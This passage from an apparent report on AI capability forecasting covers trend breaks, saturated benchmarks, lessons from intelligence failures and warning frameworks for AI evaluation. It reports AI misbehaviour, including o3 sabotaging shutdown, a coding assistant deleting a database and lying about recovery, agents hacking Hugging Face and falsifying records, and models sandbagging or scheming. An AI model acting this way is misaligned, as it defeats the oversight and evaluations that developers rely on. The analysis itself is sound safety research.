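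The cause of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the date of the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a similar problem in METR's data, where the fitted break falls in February or March 2024 and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Reasoning models may have brought a sudden jump. A fitted line that has to bend without a gap would tend to start bending before such a jump, so the fitted date could be too early.

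A later Epoch AI study, from April 2026, allowed for a jump in the trend. It compared eight curve shapes on four measures by fitting each curve to the earlier results and checking how well it predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

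Agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can mark. If training improved that kind of work in particular, all three would show it.

### A jump or a new pace?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this question in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better on cyber tasks than predicted by the 4.7-month doubling time it had estimated in February. Leaving any one model out of the February estimate moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one stray model can't explain the 4.7-month figure. Stray tasks could still have skewed it, because all the models attempted the same suite, and AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks.

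Two results can be enough for a CUSUM alarm if they average more than 2.5 standard deviations above the trend. AISI could not measure the deviations that precisely because both models had completed nearly all of its longest tasks. In May it concluded that the two results might be an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

A single jump in capability uses up part of the safety buffer once, and the developer can then reset the starting point and keep the same interval between tests. But if capabilities have started improving faster, that interval will be too long from then on.

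In its study of Anthropic, described above, METR could use unreleased models to help tell a one-time jump from a new rate of progress, though its report came 13 months after the change it identified. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. These gave METR several extra observations in a few months, when outsiders might have had only two or three.

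The estimated speed-up rose as data accumulated. Anthropic put it at 1.5× or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7× in that for Haiku 5.5, and METR put it at 1.9×. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included the new unreleased models. To allow for doubts about the index, METR gave a wider range of 1.3× to 3× for the true speed-up. That whole range is above 1×, which would mean no change, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

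### How a saturated test hides a shift

A test is saturated when the best models succeed at almost everything in it, so they can improve a lot without scoring much higher. METR released its enlarged suite only on 29 January, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer.

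METR's own formula shows how little those tasks can reveal. If a model's 50% time horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, a model would do as follows on five tasks of 20 hours each:

| Time horizon | Chance of completing each task | Expected completions out of five |
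|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 60% | 3.0 |
| 80 hours | 69% | 3.5 |
| 160 hours | 77% | 3.9 |

The horizon doubles twice, but the model completes less than one extra task on average, so eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time would barely show in the results.

A saturated test can make an acceleration look like a slowdown, because scores flatten as they approach the maximum. METR reported Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours. An analyst who fitted a trend using exactly 16 hours would underestimate growth if the true figure was higher. Statistical methods for censored data avoid this error by treating 16 hours only as a lower limit.

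Saturation also creates gaps in the series. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. It added five sets of results between 3 February and 15 April 2026, and Mythos Preview on 8 May. By August it had added nothing more, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no estimate. CUSUM and Bayesian methods take longer to detect a change when there are fewer observations, and this gap came just as models were approaching OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

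The obvious remedy is to build harder tasks before models can complete the existing ones. This is slow and expensive, partly because someone has to find out how long each task takes a person. METR's new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

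Adding tasks also changes the test, so evaluators have to run some models on both the old and new versions. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it enlarged its task suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A developer that keeps its old weights can avoid that problem.

Where enough models have taken several benchmarks, analysts can put them all on one scale. Epoch AI's index and its mathematics measure both do this with a curve in which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability θ and the difficulty b of a benchmark or question:

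expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope a describes how sharply a test item separates strong models from weak ones. When models saturate one benchmark, harder benchmarks continue the series. But a broad index, such as effective compute, can hide a sudden gain in one skill.

Evaluators can also make an existing test harder by limiting the resources models can use. AISI's token limit, described above, has this effect. The limit hides some of the growth, but without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

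A saturated test can still reveal a break from the trend if the low end of its estimate is above the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well models perform without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such work could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra came close to saturating their suite, so they could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, but even 8 minutes is above their prediction for 2028.

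Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero can hide a change of pace just as full marks can, because a model could become much better at designing evaluations before it produced one that METR wanted to use.

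## Why have intelligence services missed changes that their own evidence showed?

Tests and statistical alarms help only if the people who read the results are willing to change their minds. Intelligence services have more than once had good evidence of a major change and explained it away. Official inquiries and declassified papers show what the analysts believed, what evidence they had against it, and when the belief stopped being true.

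### Pearl Harbor, 1941

In late 1941 American officials expected Japan to attack in South-East Asia. On 27 November the US Navy warned its Pacific commanders that Japan could move within days. It listed possible targets, including the Philippines, but not Hawaii. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii.

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor*. She distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the information that pointed elsewhere. Several government agencies held signals, but nobody put them together. Some got lost among reports that suggested Japan would advance south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed them.

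RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a profile from the research organisation where she worked, sums up her theory as a failure to see the signals amid the noise, which leaves out the role of expectations. In the foreword to her book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant a habit of watching for a few familiar threats and neglecting likelier ones. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew in Hawaii picked up a clear signal from the approaching Japanese aircraft, but the officer they telephoned assumed that these were American bombers due that day.

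The officials' main belief was correct, since Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours. But they wrongly treated a likely attack in one place as a reason not to expect one elsewhere.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

After the war, the United States set up a central office, the Office of Reports and Estimates, to bring such scattered evidence together. It became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts. In October 1946, the office expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

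The analysts believed that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, and the United States and Britain had taken control of most of the world's rich ore. This belief was out of date by 1946, when the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The best evidence against it came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. The monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium the analysts credited it with in less than four years.

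In a June 1947 report, they reasoned that the known uranium reserves were too small for a project on the scale the calcium implied. They could have concluded instead that the Soviet Union had found more uranium. That summer, shipping papers showed the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant, and the CIA later confirmed from samples that it was pure enough to use there. In December the office nevertheless moved its forecast in the wrong direction, calling a bomb before 1953 doubtful.

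Analysts accepted evidence of slow progress more readily than evidence of fast progress. The July 1948 forecast, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that Soviet leaders had been seriously disturbed by a lack of progress the previous summer. A July 1949 estimate published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified papers, notes that the Soviet Union seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. The analysts suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract.

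The office had also assumed that the Soviet project would take about as long as the American one. But Soviet scientists had access to stolen American secrets and a published American account of the work, and they knew that a bomb was possible.

The forecasts failed, but a separate measuring programme worked well. The US Air Force had been flying aircraft with filters over the northern Pacific since that spring to collect radioactive dust (Burr, 2009).

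| Date in 1949 | What happened | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 0 |
| 3 September | Filters on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collect radioactive dust | 5 |
| 9 September | The CIA's director tells President Truman that the likeliest cause is an atomic explosion in Asia | 11 |
| 20 September | CIA analysts again give mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb | 22 |
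| 23 September | Truman announces the test | 25 |

CIA analysts were still predicting the first Soviet atomic bomb 11 days after their director had told the president that it had probably exploded. Burr blames the analysts' distance from scientific work. Secrecy may also have contributed, because very few people knew about the air-sampling flights.

The officials who wanted the flights hoped to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", although analysts expected no test for years. If officials had waited to start the flights until the forecast made a test likely, no filters would have been in the air. The timing of the flights also mattered, because Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence.

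### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, found that military intelligence had relied on two beliefs, together known as "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its air force. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

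By then, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had changed his plans and wanted only a limited war. *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph's study of the failure, dates the decision to October 1972, nearly a year before the war. According to ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, Israel had a report that the first stage of the attack would go only ten kilometres beyond the Suez Canal. An army that stays under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles doesn't need to destroy Israel's airfields first.

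Egypt and Syria were also beginning to meet the conception's own conditions for war. ICT, an Israeli research institute, counts hundreds of reports from 1972 and 1973 in which the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the two countries acquiring the abilities that analysts considered preconditions for an attack. These included bombers with air-to-surface missiles and Scud missiles that could deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. ICT's article defends the Mossad, so it has a reason to stress how much the Mossad knew. But it shows that the belief "no attack without these weapons" could fail in two ways. Egypt could get the weapons, or it could decide to fight without them, which an analyst who only counts weapons would miss.

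In the last days before the war, Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered on the borders in unprecedented numbers. Israeli analysts interpreted the Syrian buildup as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. One intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack was reprimanded, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. On the afternoon of 5 October, Israel learned that the Soviet Union was bringing its diplomats' families home from Syria, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. Military intelligence still gave war a "low probability", or even lower.

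The director of military intelligence changed his mind at about 4:30 the next morning and warned that war would start at 18:00. It started at about 14:00, which gave the army about nine and a half hours' warning. He had earlier promised enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way, and the army had based its plans on that promise. The army had no properly detailed plan for holding off an attack on both fronts with regular troops alone. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

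Some writers think the commission was too hard on the conception. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that analysts have to choose between explanations, and that flexible working assumptions are a normal part of analysis. That is true, but if an assumption is flexible, there should be some evidence that analysts reconsidered it. The head of research testified that he was willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his department's evaluations had never departed from it.

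Analysts have also considered the right possibility and rejected it. Penney's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* recounts that American analysts had considered whether Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose militarily, but still concluded that he would not attack.

### India, 1998

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so its ability to do so again was never in doubt. In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist BJP came to power at the head of a coalition. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) records that the party's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". American intelligence gave no warning before India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May.

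David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure, said at a press conference that officials had expected the BJP to act like a Western party, which might drop an awkward promise once in office (transcript in FAS, 1998). They also couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. Jeremiah called this the "everybody thinks like us" mindset. This thinking was wrong from the day the new government took office, if not before. Yet a CIA paper of 13 April on the government's prospects barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent, according to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

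An earlier success had made India's 1998 tests harder to predict. In 1995 American satellites spotted test preparations, and diplomatic pressure probably persuaded India to stop. But India also learned from the protest which signs the satellites could detect, and in 1998 it took care to hide them. Richelson thinks the episode may also have helped convince American analysts that India would back down again.

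Jeremiah's team had ten analysts review the evidence for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might be happening. Before the tests, only one analyst was regularly responsible for the task. But similar activity had been going on at the site for years, so the analysts would have needed to notice that the last few days were different.

India had surprised the same agencies in 1974, and the two reviews reached similar conclusions. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the earlier review found that each agency had assumed the "other guy" was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. It led to a recommendation that specialists examine all the satellite images analysts had asked for. Twenty-four years later, Jeremiah complained that a great deal of material was still ending up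 "on the cutting room floor" unexamined.

### Iraq, 1990 and 2002

American agencies misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme twice, in opposite directions. In November 1990 they found no sign of a formal, coordinated weapons programme, so they concluded that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to building one than almost anybody had expected.

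In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons and was making chemical ones. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had essentially stopped work on enriching uranium in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

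The WMD Commission's *Case Study* criticises analysts for letting a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction become a presumption. The suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors. But the analysts came to demand proof that Iraq had no such weapons, and some took evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

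Iraq's purchase of strong aluminium tubes became the main evidence for a nuclear programme. Most agencies concluded that the tubes could work in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed anyone's mind.

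Reports of Iraqi mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account. The WMD Commission noted that daily briefings on the same subject could make a claim seem well confirmed even when every report came from the same source.

### What evaluators could get wrong in the same way

Developers depend on premises that resemble the Israeli conception, such as the belief that a precursor capability must appear before a dangerous one. If a model can do the dangerous task without the precursor, repeating the test for the precursor won't reveal this, just as counting Egypt's bombers couldn't reveal that Sadat had changed his plans. A safety buffer is also a promise of warning, like the one the Israeli army received. Anthropic was more candid about its buffer, admitting in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer's size.

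Harmless explanations are also easy to find in AI. OpenAI's staff had one for the security alert of June 2026, because some hacking is normal in a hacking test, much as some troop movement is normal in a military exercise.

The mistake of November 1990 was to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing was there. How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before looking, that a weapons programme exists, and let d be the chance of finding it if it does. If the search finds nothing and there are no false alarms, the probability that the programme exists is now

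p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the analysts start with a 50% probability that a programme exists. If they would have found a programme nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If they would have found it only one time in five, the probability is still 44%. The same formula applies to AI evaluations, where p is the chance that a model has a dangerous ability and d is the chance that an evaluation would detect it. Poor elicitation makes d small, so a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

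The problem of divided information also applies to AI. Security staff, evaluators and the engineers who train a model can each see something odd and assume that another team is dealing with it. Schelling included dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise, in a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). Evidence can also be split between companies, as it was between OpenAI and Hugging Face after the break-in.

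Putting everyone in one office doesn't fully solve the problem. The United States did roughly that after Pearl Harbor but still missed the Soviet bomb. In Israel, only one organisation evaluated intelligence for the whole government, so nobody could present a competing view. The Agranat Commission thought this had seriously harmed the government's judgement.

False alarms affected the cases differently. In September 1949, radioactive dust set off the American detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had natural causes, so staff judging by that record would have given the new alert less than a 1% chance of being real. Instead, they sent up more aircraft, had two laboratories analyse the dust separately, and compared the results with rainwater that the navy had collected. In India and Egypt, years of similar activity had made analysts less attentive, and they had no comparable physical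 test to settle the question. AI evaluators usually have one, because they can follow a suspicious result with a better experiment on the same model.

The overcorrection on Iraq is the hardest of these errors to guard against, because it came from trying to learn from an earlier failure. The agencies had once failed to find a hidden programme, so they came to treat concealment as the normal explanation when they found nothing. Evaluators could make the same mistake with models that deliberately underperform. They have reason to doubt a low score if there are signs that the model recognises tests. But if they treat a high score as proof that the model is dangerous and a low score as proof that it is hiding its abilities, no result could ever show that it is safe. Evaluators need to say how a model that lacked the ability would behave differently from one that was hiding it.

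### Are such failures inevitable?

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that many of the causes are dilemmas with no solution, and that the usual remedies solve some problems but create others. For example, worst-case analysis guards against complacency but produces false alarms. A devil's advocate ensures that someone always argues the other side, but people can learn to ignore a colleague whose job is to disagree. Betts also blamed leaders more than analysts, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

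The cases support what he says about remedies. The central intelligence office created after Pearl Harbor failed to predict the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The American protest that stopped an Indian nuclear test in 1995 helped India hide its preparations in 1998. Analysts learned in 1991 that they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs, and that lesson led them to overestimate the programs in 2002.

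These cases fit his view of leaders less well. In 1949 and 2002 the analysts themselves were wrong. In 1973 the defence minister followed the advice of his army and intelligence chiefs, and the Agranat Commission decided that he had no duty to do more. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimates on Iraq. But Israel's cabinet set up the Agranat Commission and President Bush set up the WMD Commission, so there is reason for some caution about findings that clear political leaders and blame intelligence officers.

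Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) is more hopeful. Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with plots that the authorities had stopped, while most earlier writers had studied only the failures. He concluded that general warnings are common but rarely enough to prevent an attack. Officials need specific information about what is about to happen, and leaders have to be receptive to it. On this view, better information about Hawaii would have helped the commanders at Pearl Harbor more than a better imagination.

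A defender of Wohlstetter could reply that nobody collects specific information about a danger they don't expect. In 1973 the director of military intelligence chose not to use additional means of gathering information because he was confident there would be no war. In 1998 satellites monitored India's test site regularly but not constantly, because other countries seemed more urgent. Dahl is probably right about what stops an attack, but the expectations Wohlstetter described affect whether anyone looks for specific information.

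A different objection is that these failures look obvious only afterwards. Best notes that scholars who study the history of intelligence don't think surprises can be eliminated. Some secrets were also very well kept. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, more than 93% of Egypt's officers were unaware of the attack two days beforehand. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up his weapons. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argued that the analysts' conclusion was the most plausible one available. Better methods would have made them less certain, but would probably not have led them to the truth.

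A belief that ends in disaster may have been right for years beforehand. An analyst who predicted every year from 1975 to 1998 that India would not test a nuclear weapon would have been right 23 times out of 24. Investigators who looked only at 1998 would judge the analyst incompetent.

These are good reasons not to judge analysts by results alone, but they don't excuse every failure. The CIA had records of the calcium shipments in its files in 1947, and the dimensions of Iraq's rocket tubes had been known since 1996. Analysts could have seen at the time that these facts conflicted with the official view. The annual forecast about India, however often it was right, would have been useless as a warning of a test.

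A leader doesn't have to believe that an attack is likely in order to prepare for one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more evidence. In a simple version of that choice, let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss that acting early would prevent. It is worth acting once the probability of an attack is greater than

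C / (C + L)

If being unprepared would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off for preparing is a probability of about 5%. The army could therefore have been wrong not to prepare even if Israel's analysts were right to call war improbable. The Agranat Commission found that the chief of staff should have recommended calling up some of the reserves at the beginning of that week, and many more by 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions remained unclear. AI developers reasoned the same way when they added safeguards to a model because they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability.

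### What evaluators can do that analysts could not

Evaluators can run experiments that were impossible for analysts judging whether Egypt would attack in 1973. They can run a model a hundred times, change its tools, and fine-tune a copy to see what else it can do. They can also test their premises. If they think a dangerous ability requires a precursor, they can look for a model that has the ability without the precursor, or remove the relevant tool and see whether the model finds another way.

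They can even estimate d, the chance that a search would succeed. One team could train a skill into a model without telling the evaluators, who would then try to find it. Repeating this with many models would show how often the evaluators find the planted skill. The result would apply only to skills like the ones planted, but intelligence agencies had no test as good, because they could not plant real bomb programmes for their analysts to find.

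The cases also differ in what analysts had to judge. At Pearl Harbor, in 1973 and in 1998, analysts largely knew the attacker's or tester's basic abilities but misjudged what a few people would decide. These cases are a poor guide to capability testing, which measures what a model can do. They are more relevant to whether a model will misuse its abilities, where assuming that "everybody thinks like us" is an obvious risk. The Soviet bomb and Iraq are closer to capability testing, because analysts had to infer a hidden ability from indirect evidence.

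India could study an American protest and change its methods before its next nuclear test. A model with fixed weights can't learn from one evaluation to the next unless someone gives it a memory or puts the information in its prompt. A later model might learn from earlier evaluations if its developer trains it on published descriptions of them. People who misuse a model can also adapt.

Only people with access to a model can experiment on it. A government that wants to know what a company's unreleased model can do is in much the same position as an analyst studying a closed country. It sees public statements, a few incidents and whatever the company discloses. In the case of METR's report on Anthropic, those disclosures did not include the most important evidence.

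Developers have a conflict of interest that the analysts in these cases mostly didn't have. Finding a dangerous ability can force a company to delay a product or spend more on safeguards, so its staff have a reason to accept a harmless explanation for the evidence. Israel's analysts accepted a harmless explanation for an army on the border even though they had no commercial reason to prefer peace.

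## How can warning methods be made into a working programme for AI?

Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning analysis. Analysts write down in advance which signs would point to an attack, and leaders agree on what they will do if those signs appear. They do this beforehand because an analyst who sees troops gathering on a border and only then asks what they mean can usually find a harmless explanation. Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst during the Cold War, wrote a classified handbook on the method in the 1970s. A shortened version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002.

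The method comes down to five steps, which evaluators could apply to a model's hacking ability:

1. Name the event precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "Dangerous hacking ability" is too vague, but "takes full control of a hardened network in at least one of ten attempts" is clear.
2. List signs that people could observe beforehand. An army has to move fuel and ammunition before it attacks. A model would probably complete more steps of the attack, or break into weaker networks, before it could finish the whole job.
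3. Decide what level of each sign calls for action, and what the action will be.
4. Make one named person responsible for watching each sign.
5. Review the list regularly. Remove signs that often appear when nothing is wrong, and add any that would have given warning of a past surprise.

The second step is the hardest, because a useful sign has to be rare when there is no threat. If a sign appears in 80% of cases with a threat and 40% of cases without one, seeing it only doubles the odds of a threat. If it appears in only 4% of the cases without a threat, seeing it multiplies the odds by 20.

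Grabo warned against simply counting signs, since one specific sign can outweigh a dozen vague ones. She also insisted that analysts have not given a warning until the people who must act understand that they have received one.

### Seven signs of losing control

In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They studied loss of control, in which an AI system goes so far beyond its limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. After four closed meetings with companies and researchers, and two simulated crises, they proposed seven indicators:

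| Indicator | Behaviour | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goals while seeming to cooperate | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Behaviour that changes with how easily a person can be influenced |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
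| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, or a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting tools, access or data beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal its developers did not intend | Success in training, but harmful methods in new situations |
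| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or reliable | Unrecorded changes to the model, declining truthfulness |

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would suggest a system was slipping out of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Resisting shutdown is an indicator. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, documented an indication of it when OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. An indication of deception came from ordinary use in 2025, when an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

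The framework also has warning levels. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm and three or more indicators in a single case. At Level 5, control measures no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now.

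However, they find that researchers or users have already seen all seven behaviours. A monitoring team therefore can't treat the mere appearance of one as an alarm, and would have to watch for changes in how often each occurs and how serious it is.

The levels also combine where a behaviour happens with how bad it is, and the two can conflict. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which suggests Level 1. But they broke into a real company's systems, coordinated outside their developer's control and sometimes falsified records. These actions could count as three indicators in one case, which suggests Level 4. Users of the scheme need a rule for these conflicts, such as always taking the higher level.

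These indicators describe how a model behaves, which is their main limitation for capability testing. An obedient model can still help a criminal do something that was impossible a month earlier. Evaluators therefore need a second list, of signs that a model is close to gaining a new ability. The behavioural list is still useful to them because a model that deceives its testers makes their results less reliable.

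### Checking the assumptions behind a result

Analysts use a key assumptions check to find beliefs that may have gone out of date, as Israel's belief about Egyptian air power had by 1973. They write down everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what would show it to be wrong. A developer that has judged a model to be below a danger threshold might produce a list like this:

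| Assumption | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | An outsider's scaffold gets a much higher score from the same weights |
| The precursor appears before the dangerous ability | Any company's model does the dangerous task without the precursor |
| Ability doubles no faster than every four months | Several results in a row fall well above the trend |
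| The model did its best | Its score rises sharply after light fine-tuning, or its reasoning mentions hiding an ability |
| Nobody outside the company has the weights | Security staff find signs of a theft |

Each entry on the right can become an indicator with its own owner. People tend to list the assumptions they already doubt and overlook those they take for granted, so someone from outside the team should lead the exercise.

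### Four explanations for a sudden jump

Suppose a new checkpoint scores 50% on a weekly hacking test, after the previous one scored 20%. The model may have a new ability, or its training data may have included the test answers. The testers may have improved the harness, or the scoring may be wrong.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method for such cases called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Counting the evidence for an explanation is misleading, because much of it may fit the others equally well.

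Heuer's usual matrix records only whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The invented matrix below instead gives the chance of seeing each result if the explanation were true:

| Result | New ability | Leaked answers | Better harness | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score stays high when testers repeat the test | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| An old model doesn't improve on the current set-up | 90% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
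| The score stays high on newly written tasks | 90% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Experts read the attempts and confirm that the model did the work | 95% | 30% | 95% | 5% |

Repeating the test helps to rule out luck but not to separate the four explanations. To use the other results, evaluators multiply each explanation's probability by the figure in its column, then rescale the products to add up to 100%. This assumes that the results are independent of one another under each explanation.

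| Stage | New ability | Leaked answers | Better harness | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 30% | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| The old model doesn't improve | 51% | 34% | 7% | 8% |
| The score stays high on new tasks | 76% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Experts confirm the work | 86% | 2% | 11% | 1% |

Heuer also advised analysts to check how much their conclusion depends on a single item. Without the old model's result, a better harness would be the most likely explanation, at 53%, and a new ability would fall to 45%. A developer that hadn't kept its old weights could not get that result.

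Each explanation calls for a different response. If answers leaked, the developer needs new tasks and still doesn't know what the model can do. If the scoring was wrong, earlier models may need new scores too. If the cause was a better harness, the ability is real and models already on sale may have it, so the developer should retest them. More than one explanation can be true, and there may be others, such as the earlier checkpoint having underperformed on purpose.

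The evidence that Heuer's method improves judgement is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it with 50 intelligence analysts in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Evaluators have more reason than intelligence analysts to use it, because an empty row in the matrix can suggest an experiment that they can run.

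### Giving each result an expiry date

A developer could set an expiry date for each evaluation result by rearranging the safety buffer condition above. With a measured ability S, a dangerous level L, a possible underestimate by a factor e, a doubling time of D months, and T and R months for testing and safeguards, the result is good for

D × log₂(L / (e × S)) − T − R months

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and testers measure 5 hours, but the true figure could be twice that. The model could then be only two doublings from danger, which would take eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months. If testing takes one month and building safeguards takes two, the result expires after five months. If the testers had measured 10 hours, it would expire after one month. At about 12 hours it would expire immediately, so the developer should already be building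 safeguards.

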